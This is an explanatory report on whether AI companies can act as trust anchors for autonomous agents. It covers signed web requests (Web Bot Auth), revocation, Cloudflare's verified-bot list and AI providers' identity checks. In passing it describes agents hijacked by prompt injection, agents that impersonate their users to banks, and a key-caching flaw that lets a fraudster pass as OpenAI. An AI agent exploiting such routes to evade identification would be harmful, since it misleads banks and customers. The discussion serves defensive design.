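# AI Providers as Trust Anchors for Autonomous Agents

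## What it means for an AI company to vouch for an agent

An AI agent is software that takes actions for someone, such as logging in to a website, buying something or filing a form, without that person approving every step. Software that logs in to an energy supplier's site and changes the tariff is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a letter to the supplier is not. South (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login). In that paper, an agent acts on decisions that a language model makes while the agent runs, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand.

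When a bank, government office or shop receives a request from an agent, it has to decide whether to act on it, and the traffic alone rarely provides enough information. Somebody has to vouch for the agent by making a statement that others then act on, such as "this request comes from our agent" or "the person behind it permitted this payment". An AI company is an obvious candidate because it often makes the model, runs the software and has an account for the person who gave the instruction.

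Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay a £400 heating bill from her bank account. The customer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that supplies the model behind the agent is the AI provider. The operator is whoever runs the agent. This could be the AI provider itself, a start-up that has built a bill-paying product on the provider's model, or the customer, using open-source software on her own laptop. The bank is the relying party, since it must decide whether to accept the request. If the bank accepts an organisation's statements without further proof, and other proofs depend on those statements, that organisation is a trust anchor. A border guard treats a foreign passport office this way, checking that the passport is genuine but accepting the office's statement of the holder's date of birth.

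Usage of the term "provider" varies. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal for extending an existing login standard to agents, groups training, deploying and hosting an agent under "agent provider". The difference between these roles matters in the heating bill example because the company that trained the model may know very little about how the start-up has set up its product.

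### Signatures and revocation

Digital signatures protect statements sent over the internet against forgery. The signer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to publish. The signer's software uses the private key and the message to calculate a signature, a string of characters sent with the message. Anyone with the public key can check whether the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. If someone changes £400 to £4,000 after signing, the check fails. It isn't feasible to work out the private key from the public one, so the bank can verify signatures without being able to forge them.

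A signature protects only the text it covers. If the signed text includes the bank's web address but not the amount, someone can change the amount and the check will still succeed. The check also shows only that someone with the private key signed the text, and that could be a thief. The bank also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the right company. It can fetch the key from the company's website, but then one trust anchor depends on another, because the bank must trust a certificate authority, an organisation that signs certificates binding a website's name to a cryptographic key.

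A credential is a signed statement about an agent or its principal that a relying party can check. Most credentials expire. Revocation means withdrawing one before it expires so that relying parties stop accepting it. This is harder than issuing a credential, because every party that might still accept it has to learn that it was withdrawn. In the heating bill example, the customer might withdraw her permission, or the operator might discover that an attacker has taken over her agent and withdraw the agent's credential. The AI provider might also learn that someone has copied its private key. It must then withdraw the key, and relying parties will stop accepting every agent that depends on it until a new key is in place.

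South calls revocation "largely unsolved" when one agent delegates part of its authority to another, because a bank can keep accepting the second agent's credential after the user has revoked the first agent's. One partial remedy in the white paper is a credential limited to a fixed number of operations. A single-use credential can pay only one bill, even if the bank learns of the revocation late.

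### Five questions about one payment

Before it releases the £400, the bank might want to know:

1. who operates the agent;
2. which agent this is, down to its configuration;
3. who the principal is;
4. what the principal authorised;
5. whether this agent behaves safely.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, gives a similar list and adds how to stop the agent and how to put things right afterwards. The questions are kept separate because different parties know the answers, and someone who can answer one well may know nothing about the next.

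The operator knows that it operates the agent, and it can sign each request with its own key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard for such signatures, explains that a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at a certain web address signed the message. The signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. To link that web address to a company it could sue, the bank needs a contract, a register or another party's assurance.

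Knowledge about an agent is usually split between companies. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model from the configured agent (its instructions, tools and access rights) and from the particular copy running at a given moment, of which there may be thousands. The model's maker knows the model, while the company that built the agent knows its configuration. Most agents combine one company's model with another company's layers on top, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which describe 30 agent products as of the end of 2025. A credential could carry fields naming the provider, model and version, and South expects businesses to adopt this pattern first. But the fields are only as reliable as whoever fills them in, and some operators could not fill them in at all. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents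 on shared access keys, which identify the organisation but not which of its agents is acting.

The bank is better placed than anyone else to identify the principal, because it checked who she was when she opened the account and she can prove her identity again by logging in. An AI provider knows its own subscriber, but the bank needs a way to link that subscriber to its account-holder. Existing login technology can provide this link. The customer signs in at the bank and approves the agent, which then receives a token, a small digital pass to present with its requests. South wants that token to name both the user and the agent, so that the bank's records show who delegated and who acted. For this bill, the AI company's word about the customer's identity therefore adds almost nothing. It would count for much more at an office that had never dealt with her, such as one receiving a first claim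 for a benefit.

The customer knows what she authorised, and whoever took her instruction has a record of it. This is often the AI provider, since she typed the instruction into its app. Delegated authority is the permission that a principal gives an agent, including its limits and end date. Translating a plain-English instruction into limits that a bank can enforce is the hard part. For example, "pay the heating bill" doesn't specify whether the agent may pay £400 when the usual bill is £90. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with signed "mandates". One records the customer's general instruction, and another records her approval of a specific purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how the protocol cryptographically ties the authorisation to the contents of the transaction. South notes that for tasks approved in advance, the agent may generate the purchase mandate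 itself if the conditions of the general mandate are met exactly.

If the signing key is on the customer's phone, the bank can check her approval without relying on the AI company, but if the company's servers sign, the bank must rely on the company's account of what she said. Business customers require a further check, because the employee who gave the instruction may not have the right to spend the money. *Provable Authority* proposes checking an agent's authority against the same organisational record that governs human delegates.

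Nobody fully knows whether the agent behaves safely. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so a credential that certifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An attacker can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or an invoice (prompt injection), and the agent will still hold genuine credentials. Even if the operator is reputable, the customer is real and her permission is valid, the £400 could still go to the wrong account unless the permission names the payee and the bank enforces that restriction.

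The AI provider can test its model, but Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that reliability is a property of the deployment. The same product poses a different risk with read-only access than with the power to move money, an action they class as irreversible. Hsu, a former acting head of the US regulator for national banks, and colleagues find no shared standard for stating or testing such reliability in finance. They propose a profile that sets out what an agent may do, how independently, and under what controls. At the lowest level of assurance, the deploying institution asserts the profile from its own evidence. At the next, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, a qualified outsider runs the tests. A new model version can void the profile. The paper is a working draft. Public information on third-party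 testing is still scarce, and the AI Agent Index found none for 23 of its 30 products.

### Agents that look like the customer

The agent described so far declares itself, but many agents do not. An agent can work inside the customer's own browser, where she has already logged in, and the bank then receives the same cookies and device signals it would receive from her. Anthropic's browser extension is one example, and *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes it "clicking, typing, and filling out forms the way a person would". The extension's listed permissions include one for identifying itself to Anthropic's servers but none for identifying itself to the website it is using. Most products in the *2025 AI Agent Index* do not disclose by default that they are AI, either to their users or to third parties.

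South calls this impersonation, as opposed to delegated authority. The five questions fail here because the bank sees only the customer and has no reason to ask about an operator. Loosemore advises treating a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, but no longer as proof that a human pressed the button.

The bank could instead try to detect the software. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Browser details such as screen size and plug-ins separated agents poorly when several shared the same browser, but behaviour separated them well. For example, some agents pasted text where people typed it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. Their classifier, trained on such signals, detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of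 Cloudflare, a large web security company, detected one.

That is a better detection result than most descriptions of these agents would suggest, but it covers only three tasks on one website, and Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may move more like people. Even perfect detection would tell the bank only that software was acting, not whether the customer had asked for the payment. For undeclared agents, Loosemore therefore relies on safeguards around the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

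### One company, several answers

Now suppose that a single AI company makes the model, runs the agent on its own servers, bills the customer every month and shows her the box where she approves the £400. The company knows that it operates the agent, which model version is running and which tools it switched on. It also has a subscriber record, the text of her instruction, a log of her approval and the results of its own safety tests. It could put all of this into one signed message, which the bank could check with one public key. Gathering the same information from separate parties would take the bank far more work, which is why this arrangement could come about without anyone planning it.

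*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already assigns agent developers the job of building the systems that issue credentials and designing delegation so that agents carry verifiable proof of who authorised them. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues however that no single party can identify agents alone, because AI platforms do not control a shop's security systems and the vendors of those systems cannot see what the cardholder authorised. The objection is sound, and it is stronger where a start-up runs the agent and the provider supplies only the model, but a bank could still settle for whatever the AI company can offer.

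If enough relying parties settle for that, a thief who copies the company's key, or a flaw in how the company records approvals, could expose every bank, shop and office that accepts its statements at the same time. Hsu and colleagues describe the same weakness within a single firm's platform for building agents, where one defective claim about the platform undermines the profile of every agent that relies on it.

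The other risk is that if banks accept only agents signed by a short list of AI companies, those companies decide, through their choice of customers and products, whose agents can reach a bank. South foresees a "two-tiered web" in which identified agents get in and anonymous ones face restrictions. A customer who runs open-source software on her own laptop could have her agent turned away even if she has the £400, has proved her identity and has given the agent permission.

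AI companies supply little of this today. OpenAI signs the requests its cloud browser sends so that a website can confirm they come from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The signature helps identify the operator, but by itself it gives the bank no information about the agent's configuration, the principal, her authorisation or the agent's safety. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests. Anthropic's extension asks its user for approvals but keeps them in its own settings, where a bank cannot check them.

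Shopping is further along, with Google's mandates and a checkout protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. Loosemore sees the early payment schemes as a sign that a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a proper record can work together, but does not know whether the approach will carry over to benefits, health or housing. Public standards work has started with the easier case. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action, but they limit the first project to agents inside organisations. This leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which is how the customer's bank would see her agent.

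Neither product could pay the heating bill. At launch, OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* rules out purchases and financial transactions even if the user permits them. Some banks would block the agents anyway. JPMorgan Chase, for example, stops outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, as Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026).

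## How AI companies sign their agents' web requests

A bank that wants to admit some agents and refuse others has to tell them apart, but the usual clues are weak. Every web request carries a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request, but anyone can type "ChatGPT" there. The site can also see the IP address each request comes from, and many operators publish the addresses they use. But agents often run on rented cloud machines, so the address identifies the cloud company and reveals little about who is renting the machine. An operator could instead agree on a secret password with each site, but nobody could manage that across the whole web.

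Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with digital signatures. Meunier and Major, engineers at Cloudflare and Google, wrote the September 2026 version for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Several companies were already using earlier versions when an IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. Meunier and Major want sites to recognise a party they have dealt with before and, optionally, to tie that party to a domain name. The scheme must also work between an agent and a site that have arranged nothing in advance.

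### From published key to checked request

For the heating bill, the steps would be:

1. The AI provider generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a key directory, a small file at a fixed place on its website.
2. The agent's software prepares a request to the bank, signs parts of it with the private key and adds the address of the directory.
3. The bank's server reads that address, fetches the directory and finds the right key. It stores a copy so that it doesn't need to fetch the directory for every request.
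4. The server checks the signature and its expiry time, then applies the bank's own rules to the request.

A signed payment request might look like this, with invented names, shortened values and long lines broken up:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: bank.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://provider.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
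    created=1796464800; expires=1796465100;
    keyid="k7Qd..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zm9y...:

{"payee": "Heating Co", "amount": "400.00"}
```

Three of these lines, or headers, belong to Web Bot Auth:

- `Signature-Agent` gives the website where the provider publishes its keys. The label `sig1` links this header to the other two.
- `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers: here the bank's domain name (`@authority`), the type of request (`@method`), the page (`@path`) and the provider's address. The two times count seconds from the start of 1970, so this signature dates from 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 and expires five minutes later. `keyid` is a fingerprint of the public key, which tells the server which key to use, and `tag` marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth one.
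- `Signature` contains the signature itself.

The £400 is in the last line, which the signature does not cover. The draft requires an agent to sign only the site's domain name (or the full web address) and the `Signature-Agent` entry. If the agent signs only these, anyone who obtains one signed request can attach its signature to a different request to the same bank until the signature expires. Signing the method and path as well limits which requests the signature can be reused on. To protect the amount, the agent must also add and sign a `Content-Digest` header, a fingerprint of the request's contents. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and a compulsory fingerprint would slow down the rest. This default is sensible for search crawlers but poor for agents that pay bills.

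The expiry time limits how long a copied signature works. Meunier and Major recommend 24 hours at most, while Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for operators, says a minute is often enough. When the programmer Simon Willison captured a request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025, its signature was valid for an hour. A site can also reject repeated requests by accepting each nonce, a random value inside the signature, only once. The draft leaves this to the site, which would have to record the nonces it had seen.

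### What the bank learns from a valid signature

If the check succeeds, the bank has a web address and a key published there. The address serves as the agent's identity, so the bank will still recognize the provider if it changes its key. The bank can also limit or block the address, much as it does with IP addresses today.

A signature's value to the bank depends on what the bank already knows about the domain it leads to. A signature that leads to chatgpt.com is good evidence that OpenAI sent the request. One that leads to an unfamiliar domain shows only that whoever controls the domain endorses the key. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and produce valid signatures, then move to a new domain when sites block the old one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the scheme for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

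Careless programming can break even the link between address and key. If the bank's software stores keys without recording where each one came from, a fraudster can send a request that names his own directory, and the software will store his key. He then sends a second request that names chatgpt.com. The software finds his key on file, accepts the signature and attributes the request to OpenAI. OpenAI could neither detect nor stop this, because the bank's software never checks OpenAI's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up address and key as a pair.

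Even with correct software, the signature answers little of what the bank wanted to know about the heating bill:

| The bank's question | Answered? | What the signature contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the agent? | Partly | It ties the request to a web address. The bank must learn elsewhere which company controls the address and what part that company plays. |
| Which agent is this, down to its configuration? | No | A company can use separate keys for separate agents, but the signature does not identify the model version, instructions or tools. |
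| Who is the principal? | No | The scheme does not authenticate human users. |
| What did the principal authorise? | No | The scheme does not cover authorisation or delegation. |
| Does the agent behave safely? | No | A hijacked agent can still produce valid signatures. |

Other standards can fill some of these gaps. An operator can add a header describing what the agent intends to do and include it in the signature. Visa has built a payment protocol on the same signatures. But the bank still needs a reason to believe what the operator signs.

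Requests can also carry signatures from two companies. In an example from the draft, Alice's agent uses another company's remote browser to fetch a page. The agent signs its part of the request, and the browser company adds a signature that covers the agent's. The site can confirm that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but it cannot tell whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it. If an AI provider supplied the browser and a start-up ran the agent, a bank would be wrong to take the provider's signature as confirmation of what the customer wanted.

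### When a key leaks or a directory goes offline

If a thief copies the provider's private key, the provider can only delete the matching public key from its directory and publish a new one. Meunier and Major state that this is not revocation and the draft defines no way to revoke a key. A bank that has already fetched the directory keeps accepting the old key until its stored copy expires, and the provider has no way under the scheme to warn it sooner. The sample directories in the draft and in Cloudflare's guide both set this storage period to one day. With that setting, the bank could accept the thief's signatures as the provider's for up to a day after the deletion.

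Meunier and Major name short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster. Short lifetimes help if someone copies a signature, but they do little if someone copies the key, because the thief can then sign new requests and choose their expiry times.

If sites stored the directory for an hour instead of a day, the thief would have less time, but outages would do more damage. A site whose copy expires while the directory is offline can no longer attribute the agent's requests to the provider. One faulty server can therefore make all of a provider's agents unrecognisable to many banks and shops at once.

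The draft partly protects against this. A site must not discard its copy just because a fetch fails, since an outage would then withdraw the provider's keys everywhere. If the site has no usable copy, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as "unverified", which is separate from having a valid or invalid signature. Each site decides how to handle these requests. A news site might show the page anyway, while a bank would have good reason to refuse the £400 payment.

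All of this depends on the bank having fetched the genuine directory. The bank relies on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, to ensure this, and therefore on certificate authorities. An attacker who had a false certificate for the provider's domain and could divert the bank's connection could substitute a directory containing his own key. The bank would then accept his signatures as the provider's. Intruders obtained false certificates of this kind from the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011.

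Cloudflare also requires operators to sign the directory, which stops other people from copying it and registering it as theirs. The signature doesn't protect against a false certificate, because an attacker who puts their own key in a false directory can also sign the directory with it. Meunier and Major acknowledge that such extra checks add nothing to the authority that comes from TLS.

### Who signs and who checks

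OpenAI publishes the keys for ChatGPT's cloud browser at chatgpt.com and lists four companies that verify its signatures automatically: Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel. Akamai and Cloudflare carry and filter traffic for other companies' websites, HUMAN specialises in detecting bots, and Vercel hosts websites. Many sites therefore rely on another company's check instead of verifying signatures themselves. A bank that does so trusts that company as well as OpenAI.

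Google is more cautious. According to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, it signs only some requests from Google-Agent, the name its hosted agents use when they visit websites. A bank that rejected every unsigned request from Google-Agent would therefore turn away genuine ones. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well.

Anthropic also runs hosted browsers that complete tasks for users. It calls them Claude-Agent and documents them separately from the crawlers that collect data for its models. Secondhand accounts say that Claude signs its requests, but they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's published instructions.

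Amazon provides tools both for signing agents' requests and for checking the signatures. Its Bedrock AgentCore service, on which other companies build agents, includes a browser that signs requests by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, which tracks adoption. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, the web firewall sold by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has checked these signatures since November 2025 and lets verified agents through unless the site's owner decides otherwise.

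These companies do not all follow the same version of the draft. The September version requires a label in the `Signature-Agent` header, as in the sample request above, and Google already sends one. Cloudflare's guide, as of mid-2026, describes an older form without the label and warns that verification fails if the label is present. OpenAI's instructions also show the older form. An operator who followed the new draft exactly could therefore fail Cloudflare's check, even though a Cloudflare engineer co-wrote the draft. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for Google-Agent* still lists Google's agent as Verified, which is possible because Cloudflare also accepts other forms of identification, such as published IP addresses.

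### Getting onto Cloudflare's list

A valid signature is useful to an agent only once someone has decided which addresses to accept. Most website owners lack the time and information to research hundreds of operators, so the network companies keep lists. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets out the policy for the company's list. An operator must identify its bot honestly, by a Web Bot Auth signature or one of the older methods. The bot must also keep to a reasonable rate of requests and obey robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages on a site bots may visit.

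To apply, the operator fills in a form on Cloudflare's website, supplies the address of its key directory and waits for a review. Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) added a way to track applications and to declare how a bot uses the content it collects. Cloudflare has also promised faster approval to applicants with well-formed signatures. It treats a bot's signatures as verified on its network only after approving the application. Meunier and Major wanted agents and sites to need no prior arrangement. On Cloudflare's network, an operator doesn't have to negotiate with each site, but it does need an arrangement with Cloudflare.

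Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator, gives the address of the key directory and labels the agent an "intermediary", meaning that end users direct it. Cloudflare warns that a site may trust an intermediary's operator without trusting everyone who uses it, so it is experimenting with forwarding information about the end user along with the request. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same problem, that servers see the intermediary but not the person behind it.

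Cloudflare can also remove a bot from its list, for example if an attacker breaches the bot's IP addresses or if its traffic does not match its declared purpose. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced continuous checks on whether listed bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a server reports too many requests. These checks measure how a bot treats websites, so they would not detect an agent that sends £400 to the wrong account.

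Between October and November 2026, Cloudflare added a further sanction to the policy. It may now revoke the status of every bot an organisation runs if the organisation repeatedly breaks the rules, or follows them with one bot while breaking them with another. An AI provider's bill-paying agent could therefore lose its status because the same company's training crawler had ignored website owners' wishes. This gives AI companies a strong reason to make their crawlers follow the rules, but revocation would also harm customers who had nothing to do with the crawling.

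No law or internet standard requires an agent to be on such a list, but the controls that site owners use make it a condition of access in practice. OpenAI, for example, instructs owners of sites on Cloudflare to find ChatGPT's entry under "Personal Agents" and set it to "Allow". Owners of sites on Vercel don't have to do anything to let ChatGPT in. If an agent isn't listed, site owners have no such setting for it, and its operator would have to persuade each of them to write a special rule.

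Site owners have growing reason to use these controls. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites on Cloudflare is now automated, and it offers owners tools to charge for access. Meunier and Major note that a missing signature is not evidence of anything about the sender, but they leave sites free to treat unsigned requests as they like. An owner who wants less unknown traffic can admit the agents on the list and challenge everyone else.

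### The gatekeeper objection and the open registry

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare has put a centralised, curated programme on top of an open signature scheme. According to the post, operators must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare drops them from the list if they become inactive. The post accepts that this is quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but calls it gatekeeping for the wider web. Cloudflare's policy of November 2026 mentions no minimum volume, so that part of the complaint may be out of date. The rest still applies, since Cloudflare writes the rules, reviews applications and decides on removals.

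The customer who runs open-source software on her own laptop would have particular trouble, because she would have to publish a key directory, keep it online and get through a review process built for companies. Meunier and Major also warn that a key belonging to one person exposes her identity and lets sites track her, a problem that a key representing a company avoids. Web Bot Auth therefore works best for an organisation whose many users share a key, and the large AI providers fit that description better than anyone.

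Cloudflare replies that site owners are in charge. Under its *Your site, your rules* (2026), all customers can set separate rules for bots that build search indexes, bots that collect training data and agents that act for users. *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) gives owners further controls over personal agents. A site can also ask Cloudflare to switch off verification so that the site can check signatures on its own servers. This is a fair reply for a bank with its own security team, but a small shop will mostly choose from the entries that Cloudflare has approved, and those choices determine whether a new operator can reach customers.

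Cloudflare's influence may also grow beyond its own list. Google, Shopify and several browser makers support PACT, a new Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in AI agents on its network, according to Montti's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (2026).

An open registry could weaken this hold by letting other organisations publish lists that any site can use. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose a format for such lists in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*. Two of them work at Cloudflare and one at Amazon. In their draft, a registry is a plain list of web addresses, each leading to a "card" that describes one agent. The card can give the agent's name, a contact address, the location of its keys, its purpose and its expected request rate. It can also record whether a user triggers the agent's visits or the agent crawls on its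 own.

Anyone could host a registry on a public file server or in a shared code repository. For example, a consumer group could publish a list of small operators it had examined, and a bank could load that list alongside Cloudflare's. A registry can also be limited to clients with permission. The site fetches each agent's keys from the agent's own address, so whoever keeps the list does not have to handle them.

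The format could also ease the revocation problem. A registry may offer to notify sites when it removes an entry, so they don't have to wait until they next fetch the list. Sites have to sign up for these notices beforehand and, under the draft, are supposed to confirm a removal by fetching the whole list again. A bank could then stop admitting an agent soon after its key leaked, if the registry learned of the leak and removed the agent's entry.

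But operators write their own cards, and nearly every field is optional. A bank would learn what an operator claims about its agent, but it couldn't tell from a correctly formatted card whether the claims were true. Guerreiro and colleagues set no standard for admission to a registry, so its value would depend on how carefully its host checked the entries. The bank would still have to decide whose checks to trust, and a new registry would compete with lists already built into the services that carry the bank's traffic.

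## What AI companies check about their customers and their own agents

The bank can use a signature that leads to chatgpt.com to identify which company sent a request, but OpenAI can vouch only for what it knows, and it may know little about the customer with the £400 heating bill. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company "occasionally" asks users for more information, such as a government ID. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing identity checks "for a few use cases". A customer can therefore use either company's agents without ever showing that company a passport, whereas her bank checked her identity before opening her account.

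### Passports, selfies and company records

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025 and unlocked advanced models for those that passed, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The check applies to organisations that use the API, the connection through which other companies' software reaches a model. It could therefore cover a start-up that builds a bill-paying agent on OpenAI's model. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two parts, and the product determines whether a customer needs one or both:

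- In the business check, the organisation gives its legal name, address and activities. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents and evidence that the applicant has the right to act for the organisation. It may compare these with public registers and screen for risk.
- In the identity check, a person photographs an original passport, driving licence or similar card and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

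OpenAI doesn't name the contractor for this check, but developers who have been through it say it is Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses.

If the start-up passes both parts, OpenAI has good evidence that the company exists and that a real person completed the form, but it has learned nothing about the start-up's customers. When the check was new, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that it verifies organisations, not their individual users.

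Anthropic's check is similar. An individual shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona collects and keeps the images. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic stores no copies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts digital ID cards or mobile driving licences.

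A forged passport that fooled Persona could produce a verified account at each company, so a bank that relied on both companies' identity checks would have less evidence than two independent checks would provide.

Anthropic also promises to use verification data only to confirm who someone is and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and not to share the data beyond its fraud-prevention contractors unless the law requires it. That promise is reasonable for chatbot users, but it would prevent Anthropic from telling the bank the customer's verified name. Telling the bank only that "this user has passed our check" would not help it much, because it could not match the user to one of its account-holders.

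### Stricter checks for cybersecurity work

AI models that find flaws in software can help both the people who fix those flaws and the people who exploit them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore restrict some of this work and run programmes that allow it for applicants who pass further checks. These programmes are OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program.

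| Programme | Who can apply | What the company looks at | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak, for individuals | Adults with a paid plan, in some regions | Government ID, account security, intended use | Persona, then OpenAI |
| Daybreak, for organisations | Businesses and other organisations | Company identity, security capabilities, planned work | Persona, then OpenAI |
| Cyber Verification Program | Organisations, plus individuals for the "Defense" tier | Identity, a description of the work, a declaration about security controls | Persona for identity, then Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier |
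| Fairwind Program | Organisations, through Google Cloud | Security history and record of ethical operations | Google, which names no contractor and no identity document |

The individual version of Daybreak checks a person most thoroughly. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, "know-your-customer" checks like those banks make, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. The user must also register a physical security key, a small device holding a private key that nobody can copy off it. The ID check connects a real person to the account once, and the security key then protects each login. If OpenAI offered the bank a statement about one of these users, the bank would have reason to take it seriously.

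Persona first runs a "Know Your Business" check on organisations, and OpenAI then assesses their eligibility itself, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Anthropic relies partly on what applicants declare about their own security. Customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must also prove that they control their cloud accounts, for example by running a command that Anthropic supplies.

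Google checks each partner organisation and leaves it to check its own users. Partners must authenticate each user, give access only to their security teams and track what employees do. The programme had more than 650 partners when it launched in September 2026, according to Flynn (2026) in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

All of these checks help a company decide whom to assist with potentially dangerous work. They don't establish whether someone may spend money from a particular bank account, or cover agents that serve the public. OpenAI forbids members from using Daybreak in products for their own customers, and Google forbids partners from sharing access. A verified start-up could still run a bill-paying agent on an ordinary OpenAI model, but its Daybreak approval would not apply to that agent.

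Anthropic has gone slightly further by accepting applications for "managed services", in which a security firm's staff use the model on a customer's systems. The firm must describe how the service runs, who operates the model and what the customer receives, and a company officer must sign off. This information is close to what a bank would want to know about an agent's operator. But the customers in these services never interact with the model, and Anthropic is not yet reviewing products that customers use themselves.

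OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Identifying the agent as well as the customer

Google Cloud customers can now assign each agent a unique cryptographic ID that accompanies everything the agent does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in April 2026 that each ID would map to rules on what the agent may do. The IDs would also let the many organisations whose agents share access keys trace an action to one agent.

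An outside bank would gain less from the ID. The organisation that runs the agent decides which permissions to attach to it, so the bank would still need a reason to trust that organisation. The bank would also have to learn how Google's IDs work, and then every other provider's.

A shared standard could reduce that work, and AI companies are cooperating on standards for agents. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that rival companies were creating protocols together because agents need to communicate with each other. Two agents can exchange messages in the same format without either proving whom it acts for, so the project is not evidence that the companies have agreed on how to vouch for customers.

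### The case for the provider

The best argument for having AI providers vouch for agents rests on what providers can see of an agent's activity, more than on identity checks. A provider that runs an agent on its own servers has a record of the customer's instruction and approvals and can follow the agent from site to site, while a bank sees only the requests to its own website. If hijacked agents began sending money from customers of fifty banks to the same unfamiliar payee, each bank would see a few odd payments, but the provider could see the whole pattern.

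The provider can also immediately stop an agent that runs on its own servers. Once the provider shuts it down, the agent sends no more requests, even if no bank has been told. Revoking a credential can't stop an agent that runs elsewhere as immediately, because banks have to learn of the revocation first. For example, a bank may go on accepting a leaked signing key for a day after the provider deletes it.

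Providers already use some of these powers. Anthropic requires most members of its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access. OpenAI can remove individual users from Daybreak if they no longer have a qualifying security key.

When little is at stake, such as when an agent looks up a tariff, a website might reasonably accept the agent on the provider's word alone. For a £400 payment, however, a bank needs the provider to know who is giving the instructions, report its own failures and keep intruders out.

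### When the account-holder is not the user

If a start-up runs the agent, the provider's account record names the start-up. The provider sees whatever text the start-up's software sends to the model, which may not include the customer's name or her original instruction. The provider can cut off the model but not the rest of the agent, so the start-up's software may still be logged in at the bank.

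A provider can know even less when its model runs on another company's cloud. Anthropic, for example, closes its cybersecurity programme to most customers who use its models through Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings. Some organisations also have a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers, so it might have no record of what the customer asked for if a payment is disputed.

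Resale is a more serious problem because it makes the account record misleading. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It linked the attackers' low costs to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

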